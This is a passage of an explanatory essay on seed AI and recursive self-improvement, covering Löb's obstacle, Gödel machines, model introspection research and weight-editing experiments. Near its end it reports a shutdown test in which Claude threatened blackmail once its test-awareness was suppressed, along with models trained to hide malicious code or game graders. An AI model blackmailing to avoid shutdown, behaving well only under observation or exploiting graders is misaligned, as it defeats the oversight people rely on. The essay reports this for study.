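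The proof needs sentences that refer to themselves and three rules, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) calls the Löb conditions. First, if the system can prove both A and "A implies B", it can prove B. Second, if it can prove A, it can prove that A is provable. Third, the system itself can carry out this kind of reasoning about provability.

Suppose the system has proved "if X is provable, then X". Gödel's method supplies a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then X". The system can now argue as follows:

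1. Suppose L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then X" is provable, because it is equivalent to L.
2. "L is provable" is provable too, by the second condition. From these two, the system can prove X.
3. If X is provable, then X is true, by the starting assumption.
4. So if L is provable, X is true. But this is exactly what L asserts, so the system has now proved L.
5. L is therefore provable, and by step 4 X is true.

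The system has proved X without using any fact about X.

### Why an agent cannot approve its own copy

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this theorem to self-modifying AI in 2013. Two workshops at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) helped refine the work, according to the announcement of their draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. Agents "tile" if each approves building another much like itself, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes the central question as how the first agent can trust the later ones to keep to its objective.

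Suppose agent A acts only when it has proved that an action is safe. It wants to build agent B, which follows the same rule and uses the same axioms but finds proofs faster. A can't list everything B will ever do, so it needs a general argument:

- B will do something only if B has proved it safe.
- Whatever B proves is true.
- So whatever B does will be safe.

The second line is "if X is provable, then X" for every statement about safety that B might prove. By Löb's theorem, A can establish this only for statements that A can already prove. A would therefore have to anticipate each of B's proofs, which would leave little reason to build B. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

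A could use stronger axioms than B. Call B's system T₀, and let T₁ be the same system with an added axiom that everything T₀ proves is true. T₂ adds the same kind of axiom about T₁, and T₃ about T₂. An agent with T₃ can approve a successor with T₂, which can approve one with T₁, which can approve one with T₀, where the chain stops. Starting with a higher-numbered system only delays this, and each new agent has a weaker logic than the last, even though the goal is to build a superintelligence.

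A Gödel machine meets the same obstacle when it considers a new proof searcher. The old version must be able to show that whatever the new one proves is true before it can justify the switch on the grounds that the new one will make only rewrites it has proved useful. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem still holds, because it covers only rewrites that the machine manages to prove useful, but there may be fewer of these than he expected. Even doubling the searcher's speed may be hard to justify, because finding proofs sooner helps only if acting on them is good. Rewrites whose benefits don't depend on later proofs avoid the problem. One example is the change from 10 steps to 5 when the axioms limit what any further search could gain.

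Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered partial solutions themselves. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) reports that they constructed two endless sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next, and the agents' logic never falls below a set strength. The paper adds another solution, based on what an agent may assert rather than on what is true or provable. It also considers restricting which parts of its source code a machine may rewrite, which would make the machine less of a seed AI.

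*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* attributes the problem to the usual formal models of knowledge and belief. Many of them assume that whatever an agent knows is true, or at least that it never believes a contradiction. If the agent can also form sentences about its own beliefs, those beliefs become inconsistent by Löb's theorem. The paper proposes two logics that avoid this and still give a defensible account of human knowledge and belief.

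Another approach doesn't require certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong had not shown that such agents would approve their successors, but the paper sketches some basic results of this kind for agents that maximize expected utility. Reasoning with probabilities would suit a machine that has to allow for faulty hardware and an uncertain world anyway. But if the risks are independent, an agent that is 99% sure of each successor can be only about 37% sure of a chain of a hundred.

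### Attempts to build one

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, worked on an implementation. He described its progress in an October 2013 interview with MIRI, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*. He had designed Sleight, a programming system in which a running program can read and change its own code, its variables and the record of what it is doing. Programs can also inspect and change one another. A program can easily cripple itself, but it can't crash the underlying system.

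Sleight divides the machine's work into tiny blocks and lets a program interrupt itself between any two of them. On an ordinary desktop computer, a program had about 50 million chances a second to examine itself. Older designs for such systems were based on an imagined infinite tower of interpreters, each running the one below. Steunebrink used a single interpreter and a stack of saved states, and called the result a "reflective bungalow".

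He thought he had solved the technical problem of letting a program inspect itself at any time, but the Gödel machine was still "ongoing work". He was writing the rules by which Sleight operates into a program that runs on Sleight, which would give the machine its axioms about itself. He named Löb's theorem as a possible theoretical obstacle. He also wanted to see how well existing theorem provers would work on code that is running while they reason about it and that contains the theorem prover. They are normally used on the assumption that the code does not change. Changing a running program is also risky, because a bad change may leave nothing able to reverse it. An agent can change a copy of itself instead, but if the copy is flawed and powerful, the agent may be unable to stop it.

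Other researchers doubted that proof was the right basis for AI. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) saw value in the hope that such agents could prove their actions ethical, but noted that AI's recent successes had come from a shift from logic to statistical learning. A proof about a large trained network would have to connect billions of weights with its future behaviour. The later systems named after the Gödel machine test their rewrites instead of proving them useful.

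In 2013, Steunebrink was working on AERA, a system meant to grow steadily from a small "seed" program, as well as the Gödel machine. He wasn't optimistic that somebody could program an "ultimate algorithm", run it and wait for the singularity. He thought people might have to raise AI systems more like children, spending a lot of time with them, giving them occasional school-like tests, and correcting them when necessary.

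## Whether an AI can read and understand itself

A Gödel machine starts with an exact description of its own software, but it must still reason from that description. To improve itself deliberately, a program needs access to its code, an understanding of what the code does, and the ability to predict what a change will do.

Suppose a chess program multiplies the importance of every past game by 0.9 whenever it plays a new one. With access, the program can open its own file and find the line that does this. With comprehension, it can work out that a game counts for less than half its original importance after seven more games. Prediction means working out whether the program would win more often with 0.95, which would keep a game above half for thirteen. That depends on how quickly its opponents change their style. The code contains no information about opponents, so the program might have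 to play some games to find out even if it understood every line.

### The case for a program that understands itself

Early writing on seed AI often treated access as if it brought the other two abilities. Yudkowsky argued in his 1999–2000 plan that once an AI could read its own machine code, there wouldn't "be any part of its own source code an AI can't understand", and that it could then optimize the code. KurzweilAI reported his announcement of Flare, a programming language that he said would let an AI "introspect and tinker with its own source code". An early version of LessWrong's entry on seed AI contrasted people, who can't redesign their brains to learn faster, with an AI that "has access to all its own programming".

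The plan also contained a much better argument. Yudkowsky observed that in ordinary software, only the programmer's mind, or at most documentation for people, holds the knowledge of how the parts fit together. He wanted to put this knowledge into the program itself. Suppose a program switches off a pump when the water in a tank reaches 80 centimetres. The code contains the number 80 but not the reason for it. In Flare, the programmer could attach a note to that line explaining that the tank overflows at 90 centimetres and the pump takes a few seconds to stop. An AI that could use the note would know to raise the limit for a taller tank and lower it for a pump that takes longer to stop.

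In a later stage of the plan, programmers would document the AI's own code for it in this way. The AI would then replace as much of that code as possible with code it generated from the design. For the final seed AI, the designers would also explain their reasoning. It would seldom have to guess what a part was for, because its builders had told it or it had written the part itself. Its codic cortex would fill in whatever the notes left out.

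This was a reasonable expectation for a program written by hand, because somebody had a purpose for every line. But a note records what the programmer intended, and where there is a bug, the code does something else. Notes also go out of date. For example, a note about a pump becomes wrong when an engineer fits a faster one. A program that keeps rewriting itself has to keep rewriting its notes too.

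Even perfect notes would not always make it possible to predict what a program will do. A short program could play perfect chess by following every possible game to its end. A programmer could understand every line of it, but nobody knows whether White would win, lose or draw if the program played itself.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1953, the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no single procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property. The proof applies to any property that concerns what a program outputs for its inputs, not how its text looks, and that some programs have and others lack.

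The proof shows that any such procedure could be used to tell whether any given program ever stops, which Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do for every program. Suppose somebody had a checker that decides, for every program, whether it doubles each number it receives. To find out whether some other program P ever stops, they could write a program Q that first runs P and then doubles its input. Q doubles every number if P stops, and never outputs anything if P runs forever. Running the checker on Q would therefore show whether P stops, so the checker can't exist. With small changes, the same construction works for any other property of this kind, including "never gives a harmful answer".

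Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but a seed AI only has to understand its present version and the changes it is considering, so the theorem doesn't show that it can't understand itself. Some programs are easy to understand, such as one whose only instruction is "multiply the input by 2". A program that checks other programs can also handle a great many of them if it is allowed to answer "don't know" for the rest. Programmers can make checking easier by writing in a restricted language, for example one in which every loop has a fixed number of repetitions, so that every program stops. Running a program for a thousand steps also shows what it does in those steps.

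A self-improving program could reject every change that it can't analyse. It would then miss some good changes, as a Gödel machine does when it ignores improvements that it can't prove beneficial.

The theorem is even less of an obstacle to understanding a neural network. A network performs a fixed amount of arithmetic for each fragment of text, so it always finishes, and in principle, trying every prompt up to a given length would answer any question about its behaviour on those prompts. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 fragments, there are about 10^47 prompts of just ten fragments, which is too many to try. A network is hard to understand because of its size and the way it was made.

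### Six hundred lines and 124 million weights

nanoGPT, a compact program for training language models by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, has about 300 lines of code that define the network and about 300 that train it. It relies on a large software library for the arithmetic, but an experienced programmer can read the program itself in an afternoon. It can reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. That version has 124 million weights, or roughly 200,000 for every line of code.

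The same code can run both the smallest version of GPT-2 and the largest, which has about 1.5 billion weights. The programmer changes only three settings: the number of layers from 12 to 48, the width of each layer from 768 to 1,600, and the number of parallel units in each layer that relate words to one another from 12 to 25. The larger model writes noticeably better text, but nobody could learn from the code what the model does better or how.

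A trained network could easily get access to its own weights, but understanding them would be difficult. A computer can load all the weights in moments, while a person reading one a second, day and night, would need almost four years for the small version. Nobody chose the weights one by one, so there are no reasons for each value to document. The network's designers could explain their training code to it, but not the weights, which they don't understand either.

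LessWrong warned early on that neural networks and programs produced by simulated evolution might struggle to improve themselves. In 2002, Yudkowsky thought such stand-alone methods might be useful for "shoring up the initial stages" of a general AI, but were no substitute for a designed mind. His argument that an AI could understand itself was about designed minds, whereas the systems that later became powerful were neural networks.

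### What models can report about themselves

A network might still know itself in another way. People can often say what they are thinking about, even though they can't inspect their own nerve cells. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, uses the name "privileged access hypothesis" for the similar claim that a language model can use information about its own computation that an observer couldn't reliably get from its behaviour alone.

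The best-known test comes from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. It uses activations, the numbers a network computes while processing a text. Unlike the network's weights, activations change from one text to the next. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked a model to talk about each of 50 random words. For each word, he recorded the activations just before the answer and subtracted the average for other words, which left a pattern for that word. He then told the model that somebody might have injected a thought into it, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything. A trial succeeded only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word and then named the word correctly.

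Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the test, succeeded on about 20% of trials when Lindsey injected the pattern at the best strength and in the best layer. In 100 trials without an injection, it never falsely claimed to notice one. To check whether the patterns simply made the model more likely to say "yes", Lindsey also injected them while asking unrelated questions that it normally answers with "no". It didn't say "yes" any more often. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied noticing anything but added that the ocean remained calm.

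*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models can detect injections but questions whether this counts as self-knowledge. The models may only be sensitive to irregular activity, which wouldn't require knowing anything else about themselves. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) cites findings that models detect an injection far more reliably than they identify it, and that the injection can push them towards answering "yes".

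*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) has since traced how the detection works in Gemma3-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, using 500 concepts. It found a circuit with two stages. One group of features (patterns of activity that a separate tool extracts) makes the model answer "no" by default. Features in earlier layers respond to unusual activity and suppress this group, so that the model can answer "yes". Naming the concept depends on largely separate machinery in later layers, which supports the view that a model can detect an injection without identifying the concept.

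The circuit comes from the later part of training, which teaches a model to act as an assistant. Before that stage, Gemma reported an injected thought in 42.3% of trials without one, about as often as in trials with one. Some of this later training also hides the ability. Removing the activity pattern that leads the model to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false reports from zero to 7.3%. Models may therefore detect somewhat more about their activations than they normally report.

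This is among the most detailed explanations of a model's self-reports, but it covers the answer to only one question. Even there, the activity of 4,500 features accounted for only about 62% of the variation in how often the model detected different concepts. Gemma detected some injections, but it was people, using special tools, who worked out how it had done so.

Other models do worse at reporting their own states. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers gave models an internal state associated with pain. The state changed the models' behaviour, and the researchers could still decode it from the activations where the answer forms. The models could also learn to name it without error. But the researchers found that models without that training reported it no more often than they did under comparable control states, except in one case where the rate was 2.2 percentage points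 higher.

Training may give models an advantage in explaining themselves. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that a model trained to explain its own inner workings did so better than other models could, even more capable ones. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes an experiment in which models predicted their own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random their answers are, no better than they predicted other models'. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the results on whether models have privileged access to their own workings mixed.

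*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) trained models to predict their own behaviour, and they became much better at it. But the training also changed their behaviour, so a prediction that fitted the old model could be wrong about the new one. A self-improving system would have this problem after every change to itself.

### The part of a model that it can put into words

A model's reports can cover only what it can put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026 by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, measured how much of its activity a model can put into words. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

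They built a tool called the Jacobian lens, which finds the words that a pattern of activity tends to make a model say, now or later. For each layer ℓ, they nudged the activations mathematically and calculated how the final layer would change, then averaged the result over a thousand texts. This gave a table of numbers J_ℓ. The lens then gives every word in the vocabulary a score:

scores = softmax( W_U · norm( J_ℓ h_ℓ ) )

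Here h_ℓ is the list of activations at layer ℓ. The table J_ℓ converts these activations into their usual effect on the final layer, "norm" rescales the result, and W_U is the model's table for turning the final layer into words. Softmax turns the results into shares that add up to 1. The averaging removes effects specific to any one text and leaves what the activations would make the model likely to say in general.

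When Claude completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" partway through, though the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the research, reports that replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6, so the model uses the pattern in its reasoning.

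Gurnee and colleagues call the part of the activity that the lens can describe with a few words at a time the J-space. About 25 words are active at once, and together they never account for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. To see whether this small part is what the model reports, the researchers split the pattern for each concept in two. The part in the J-space held typically 6–7% of the pattern's variation. They asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then exchanged its choice for another by swapping only one of the two parts, at equal strength:

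| Part they swapped | Share of the pattern's variation | New concept among the five likeliest answers |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the J-space | 6–7% | 59% of trials |
| Outside the J-space | about 93% | 5% of trials |

A model can therefore report a small part of its activity fairly well and hardly any of the rest, though it relies on the rest for much of what it does. Anthropic's researchers showed Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then said the passage was in French when asked, but continued it in fluent Spanish. When they emptied the J-space, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its score on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

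This is a serious gap for a seed AI, because a model trying to improve its Spanish would find little about its grammar in the part of itself that it can describe. The 10% is also a share of the model's activity, not a measure of how much of the model anyone can explain. The lens might show that "spider" is active, but it doesn't show which weights made it active or what changing them would do. It gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and it misses concepts that take more than one fragment of text to write.

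### Models that edit their own weights

Two experiments from November 2026 gave models access to their own weights. The first, *Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), used Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model with 0.8 billion weights arranged in 318 editable tables. The model could see a table's name, shape and statistics, and up to 64 of its values. It then proposed an edit and gave a reason. An ordinary program applied the edit to a copy of the model and kept the edit if the copy solved more practice problems.

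The results look like successful self-improvement. The best model raised its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 11.8% to 62.2%. On MATH500, a harder set, the best score rose from 7.0% to 32.2%. One model went from 7.0% to 24.2% on MATH500 after changing only 16 numbers.

But the model's explanations show almost no comprehension. In its most successful single proposal, it read that the average value in one table was −1.979, then multiplied another table by that number. It explained that it was undoing a mistaken multiplication by the same number, which would have required dividing. The GSM8K score still rose to 61.0%. Another explanation read, in full, "The cost of one chair is $11", which the model had copied from an answer to a practice problem.

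Ling and colleagues found that 69% of the model's 11,580 proposals were invalid, mostly because they repeated an earlier edit or broke an explicit rule. The model also tended to edit whichever tables came first in the list. When the researchers listed the tables in order, 62% of its valid edits were in the first layer, compared with 2.9% when they shuffled the list. When they replaced the model with a random generator of edits, the best GSM8K result was 32.8%, compared with 31.9% for the model in the same setting. The model beat the generator on MATH500, where the generator found no improvement with the same number of attempts. Most of the gain came from the program that tested the edits and kept the good ones.

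A much more capable editor seems to understand more. Ling and colleagues describe earlier work in which GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, analysed the same small Qwen model. Astra traced many of the small model's failures to a single direction in its activations and removed that direction from 0.016% of the weights, which raised the MATH500 score from 7.9% to 48.1%. But Astra was examining a model far smaller than itself, whereas a seed AI has to understand something as complicated as itself.

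The second experiment tested this harder case. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave four sizes of Qwen3.5 their own weights. Each could run code, examine its activations and compare edited and unedited versions on the same problems. The researchers blocked ordinary training, so the model had to work out every change itself. One tool weakened what a table of weights W contributes in a chosen direction u:

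W − α u uᵀ W

Suppose one column of W is (3, 4), and u is the direction (1, 0). Setting α = 1 removes the column's component along u, leaving (0, 4), and α = 0.5 halves it, leaving (1.5, 4). The other component doesn't change. The model has to find a direction that is active when it fails and not needed when it succeeds.

In a separate task, each model had to repair a copy of itself after the researchers had overwritten eight rows of one table with noise. They told it that some values were corrupt but not which ones. The table gives each model's share of correct answers before and after its edit:

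| Weights | Editing itself | Repairing a damaged copy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | No edit | No edit |
| 4 billion | Withdrew its edits | 0% to 0% |
| 9 billion | 47.5% to 0% | 0% to 0% |
| 27 billion | 57.2% to 63.8% in its best session | 0% to 33.0% |

The largest model's gain of 6.6 percentage points was on 490 problems it had not seen. The model seems to have understood something specific about itself. Many of its answers had run out of space, in one case because it repeated the same sentence 549 times, and its edit made running out of space less common. But before the session began, the system had given it figures on how often its answers ran out of space or ended in repetition. The repair was also probably easier than it sounds, because the noise was 200 times as large as the normal spread of the weights.

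The model was still poor at predicting whether its edits would be worth keeping. In five of eight sessions, it put forward an edit that looked promising, then withdrew it after a final test on problems it could not otherwise use. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. That fits their results, but those results come from one family of models, in which only one size succeeded.

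### Improving a successor without understanding it

A system can build a better successor by editing the training code, which is short and readable, without having to understand any weights. For example, it might change how quickly the adjustments to the weights shrink during training. It trains two small networks with the same data and compute, one using the old rule and one using the new, and tests both on problems that neither has seen. If the new rule repeatedly produces the better network, the system uses it to train the full-size successor.

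An AI could improve its training code without being able to read its own weights, which is a strong reply to the objection that networks are unreadable. People already develop AI this way, since they can't read the weights either, and AI companies have measured gains from changes to their training code. Turing expected the teacher of his child machine to know little about what went on inside it, but the lessons could still work. The system needs to understand the training code well enough to suggest sensible changes. It can then test those changes instead of predicting their effects, though testing a bad idea in a full-size training run is expensive.

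The system can no longer be sure that its successor will have the same goals. The early version of LessWrong's entry argued that a seed AI with a friendly goal would stay safe indefinitely if it could predict well enough. Like a Gödel machine, it would judge any change to its goal by the goal it already had, and so reject it. This argument depends entirely on prediction. In a hand-written program, the goal might be a labelled piece of code that the program can copy into the next version and check. A trained network has no such piece. Its successor gets any goals it has from training, and those goals may not match what the training code rewards.

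Suppose a system whose goal is to cure diseases trains a successor by rewarding correct answers to medical questions. The successor might learn to pursue that goal, or it might learn to give whatever answer the grader will accept. Both versions could score 95%. The test can't distinguish them until the grader makes a mistake that only one of them exploits.

More testing helps only up to a point. If a successor passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, it would fail 300 times a day if it did a million tasks daily. This estimate assumes that the successor behaves the same in tests as in real use.

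Anthropic's work with the Jacobian lens gives a reason to doubt this assumption. In one safety test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and discovered that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It never blackmailed the executive. But the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before Claude wrote anything, and when the researchers suppressed these and similar patterns, Claude threatened blackmail in some of the trials. Its good behaviour may have depended partly on recognizing that it was in a test. A system that judged its successor only by behaviour would have missed this.

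The lens could provide some of the missing assurance. Gurnee and colleagues applied it to two models that researchers had trained to misbehave. One model wrote malicious code, and the lens showed the words "secretly" and "trick". The other catered to the biases of the programs that graded it, and the lens showed "reward" and "bias". It showed these words even when the models' replies looked innocent. The results are encouraging, but the researchers already knew that both models had bad goals. The lens might miss a goal that has no convenient word or that affects behaviour from outside the J-space.

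A proof about the successor would give much stronger assurance, but the size of the network and Löb's theorem both make such a proof hard to obtain. Small edits to the present weights may not be safer than training a new network, even though they leave almost everything as it was, because the size of an edit is a poor guide to how much behaviour will change. Changing 16 numbers more than tripled the small Qwen model's MATH500 score.

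The argument in LessWrong's entry can therefore also count against self-improvement. A system that wants to keep its goal has a reason not to build a successor whose goals it knows it can't predict. It would have to judge the likely gain in ability worth the risk, or limit itself to changes whose effects it could follow, such as edits to its scaffold. A system that didn't care whether its goals survived could go ahead and rely on its test scores.

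## Whether self-improvements compound

A program that can improve itself may still not get very far. How far it gets depends on whether each improvement helps it find another at least as large. If each one does, a weak program might be enough to start with. Yudkowsky argued in his 2002 paper that any intelligence a program has, "no matter how primitive", is a tool for building more.

### Why a weak start might be enough

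Suppose a program starts with an ability score of 100 and its first rewrite adds 10 points. Its later scores depend on how large the later gains are:

| Size of each later gain | Score after 10 rounds | Score after 50 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the one before | 120 | 120 | Never passes 120 |
| The same as the one before | 200 | 600 | Grows steadily |
| 1.1 times the one before | 259 | 11,739 | Grows faster and faster |

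In the bottom row, the program gains 10% of its current ability each round. Another program that starts at 50 and also gains 10% a round is about seven rounds behind, so a weak start delays it but doesn't limit how far it can go. The starting level matters much more in the top row, where a program that starts at 50 with a first gain of 5 points never gets past 60.

There may also be a threshold below which a program can't improve itself at all. Yampolskiy quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who studied machines that build other machines and thought they had a critical size. Below it the process would degenerate, while above it each machine could build others more complex than itself. For example, suppose every round of rewriting adds 20% to a program's ability but introduces mistakes that lower it by 10 points. A program that starts at 60 gains 12 points and loses 10, so it rises to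 62, then to 64.4, and its gains keep growing. One that starts at 40 gains 8 and loses 10, so it falls to 38, and it has no ability left after nine rounds.

The threshold in this example is 50, but the builders of a seed AI would need to know the real one. Yampolskiy wrote in 2015 that nobody knew how intelligent or how long a program had to be to start the process. He guessed that it would need roughly human intelligence, though he didn't rule out less. If he was right, starting from a seed would save the builders little work.

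### The growth equation

A simple equation describes growth that happens continuously instead of in rounds:

dI/dt = c × I^a

Here *I* is the program's intelligence, dI/dt is how fast it grows, and *c* is a constant. The exponent *a* sets how strongly the program's present intelligence affects the speed of improvement. If *I* starts at 1 and *c* is 0.1 per year, the program takes this long to double its intelligence:

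| *a* | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 16.6 years |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years |
| 1.5 | 5.9 years | 4.1 years | 2.9 years |

When *a* is below 1, intelligence keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last. When *a* is exactly 1, growth is exponential. When *a* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the equation gives infinite intelligence after a finite time, 20 years in this example. No real machine can become infinitely intelligent, so the equation must stop applying before then. Whatever the value of *a*, the equation has no ceiling like the 120 points in the earlier example.

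Intelligence has no agreed unit, and the value of *a* depends on the scale used. If three successive versions of a program score 2, 4 and 8 on one test and 1, 2 and 3 on another, the same progress is exponential on the first test and linear on the second. A claim that *a* is above 1 therefore means little without a stated measure of *I*.

### The first nuclear reactor

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) compared self-improvement with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split other atoms. The important number is *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down 28 minutes later.

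The reaction was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out after a delay. Without them, *k* would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give a *k* of 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. How fast a reaction grows therefore depends on both how many new neutrons there are and how soon they arrive.

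For an AI, *k* stands for the return it gets when it uses its intelligence to become more intelligent. Yudkowsky described three possibilities:

- **Fizzle (*k* below 1).** Improvement may require exponentially more work for each equal gain. Suppose a million units of work bring a gain of log₁₀(1,000,000) = 6 units. Reinvesting those 6 units gives log₁₀(1,000,006), or about 6.000003, so the second round adds almost nothing.
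- **Combustion (*k* slightly above 1).** AI gradually speeds up the world economy, but no single AI contributes more than a tiny part of the progress.
- **Explosion (prompt *k* well above 1).** An AI quickly rewrites its software or gets hold of much more hardware, without having to wait for new chip factories.

The seed AI scenario requires self-improvements to compound into an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky defended this possibility partly with evidence from human evolution. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in intelligence didn't seem to need exponentially more time. He also argued that people made all their later discoveries with essentially the same brain, whereas an AI could use its discoveries to improve itself.

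Chess programs offer evidence both for and against compounding. Exponentially more computing power brings only steady gains in a program's rating. But Deep Rybka 3, a later program than Deep Blue, was rated about 500 points higher with roughly a fifth of the computing power. Better software can therefore improve play a great deal, but people wrote that software, so the example doesn't show that a chess program could have found the improvements itself.

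Yudkowsky didn't expect one law of growth to fit all these cases, and he didn't estimate *k* for AI. He wrote that nobody had a strong grasp of how hard it is to improve a general AI by adding resources or changing its algorithms. Fermi, by contrast, had understood uranium well enough to predict when his reactor would sustain itself.

Yampolskiy describes a related argument by the philosopher David Chalmers that if each AI can design one slightly more capable than itself, the series eventually reaches superintelligence. The argument assumes that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next AI, which Chalmers called the proportionality thesis. That thesis would be false if self-improvement fizzled out. Chalmers also suggested that the abilities people want to increase may have little to do with skill at designing AI.

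The philosopher Nick Bostrom also discussed the speed of an explosion in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a chapter that *Levels of AI self improvement* cites as earlier work on the question. He expressed it as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, by people or the system itself. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If optimization power grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays the same, *a* is 1 and growth is exponential. If both grow in proportion to intelligence, they cancel out, *a* is 0 and the system improves at a constant speed. Bostrom's ratio accounts for the possibility that a smarter program faces harder problems, but neither quantity has a unit, so we can't use the ratio alone to predict which will grow faster.

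### The "bootstrap fallacy"

Critics in AI research called the belief that a machine can keep improving itself without limit the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall (2007) set out the arguments for this criticism in *Self-improving AI* and then rejected it.

The critics argued mainly from experience. Learning programs had repeatedly made progress for a while and then stalled. Lenat's programs AM and Eurisko were the best-known examples, although they also came closest to the kind of learning researchers wanted. Programs that learned from experience couldn't learn outside their own subject, while more general ones "learned" only when somebody programmed them. Animals also reach a limit: chimpanzees learn, but they will never build an AI as intelligent as a chimpanzee. People learn fast in childhood, then level off.

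Another argument was that any learner fast enough to be useful could only learn a limited range of things. Any learner needs assumptions that make it favour some conclusions over others. Stronger assumptions help it learn faster, but they also narrow what it can learn and make it more likely to get stuck.

Hall replied that, by the same reasoning, evolution should have stopped at single-celled life, since more complex organisms have many more possible changes to search through. It didn't, so there must be some way to keep the search manageable.

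Hall found the example of science more convincing. A single scientist has a limited memory and lifespan and may cling to a wrong theory, but other scientists can replace that theory. He saw no upper limit on what science as a whole can learn. If people can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of such machines, which could improve itself as science does.

The example does suggest that discovery has no low ceiling, but science has also kept growing in size. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites research on industries from agriculture to semiconductors, in which steady progress has required ever more research effort. A community of AIs that never grew might keep making discoveries, but more and more slowly.

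Hall's answer also gives little support to the idea of a small seed AI. He thought that the average human mind might be just below the level needed for unlimited improvement. It would take many AIs, each as able as a research scientist, so he expected a slower takeoff than others had imagined. A faster computer would not be enough. He estimated that ten years after the first human-level AI, hardware of the same price would run it 1,000 times as fast. It could then write a book in two or three hours, but it might still not understand anything that the slower version couldn't.

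One of his reasons for expecting a slow takeoff has not held up. He predicted that early human-level AIs would work as secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers, but AI companies now use language models for much of their programming.

### Limits and replies

Yampolskiy collected many possible obstacles to recursive self-improvement. By his figures, a compiler that optimizes its own code gains perhaps 20% the first time, 3% the second and soon nothing.

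Matt Mahoney made a more general argument. He considered a sequence of programs in which each program writes the next without any outside information. Anyone could reproduce the *n*th program from the first program and *n*. The number one million takes only about 20 binary digits to write, so the millionth program can contain only about 20 binary digits more information than the first. In general, the extra information grows no faster than the logarithm of *n*.

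Mahoney's limit is less severe than it sounds, because a program can have great ability while containing little information, as the short program for perfect chess shows. A program can use computing time to work out better methods from what it already contains, and the new methods may take up very little space. The limit also doesn't apply to a program that learns from experiments or other outside data.

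Yampolskiy also gives a supposed proof that self-improvement is impossible. The argument is that a program able to produce a more intelligent one must already be that intelligent, because it could solve any problem by first producing the successor. But this ignores the time needed to produce the successor. A program that needs a year to write a successor that answers in one second is less able than the successor.

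Accumulating errors are a more practical problem. Even if each rewrite has only a 1% chance of adding a harmful bug that no test detects, the program will probably have at least one such bug after 100 rewrites. Better tests would help, but a program can't respond to an undetected bug by restoring an earlier version.

Self-improvement might also stall if a program becomes harder to understand faster than it gets better at understanding itself. It could start out able to analyse itself and lose that ability as it grew. This would matter less for an AI that only edits and tests its training code.

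Computation also has physical limits, but they are very far from anything people have built, and reaching them would end an explosion without preventing it. *Levels of AI self improvement* quotes a similar conclusion by Kaj Sotala, who accepted that prediction has real limits but thought that an AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), however, names François Chollet among the critics who think that diminishing returns or other constraints would prevent AI from rapidly escaping human understanding and control.

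### Estimates of returns to software research

Recent studies use algorithmic efficiency in place of "intelligence" because it is easier to measure. It doubles when better methods can train an equally able model with half the compute. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training compute needed to match GPT-2's accuracy in predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so efficiency grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

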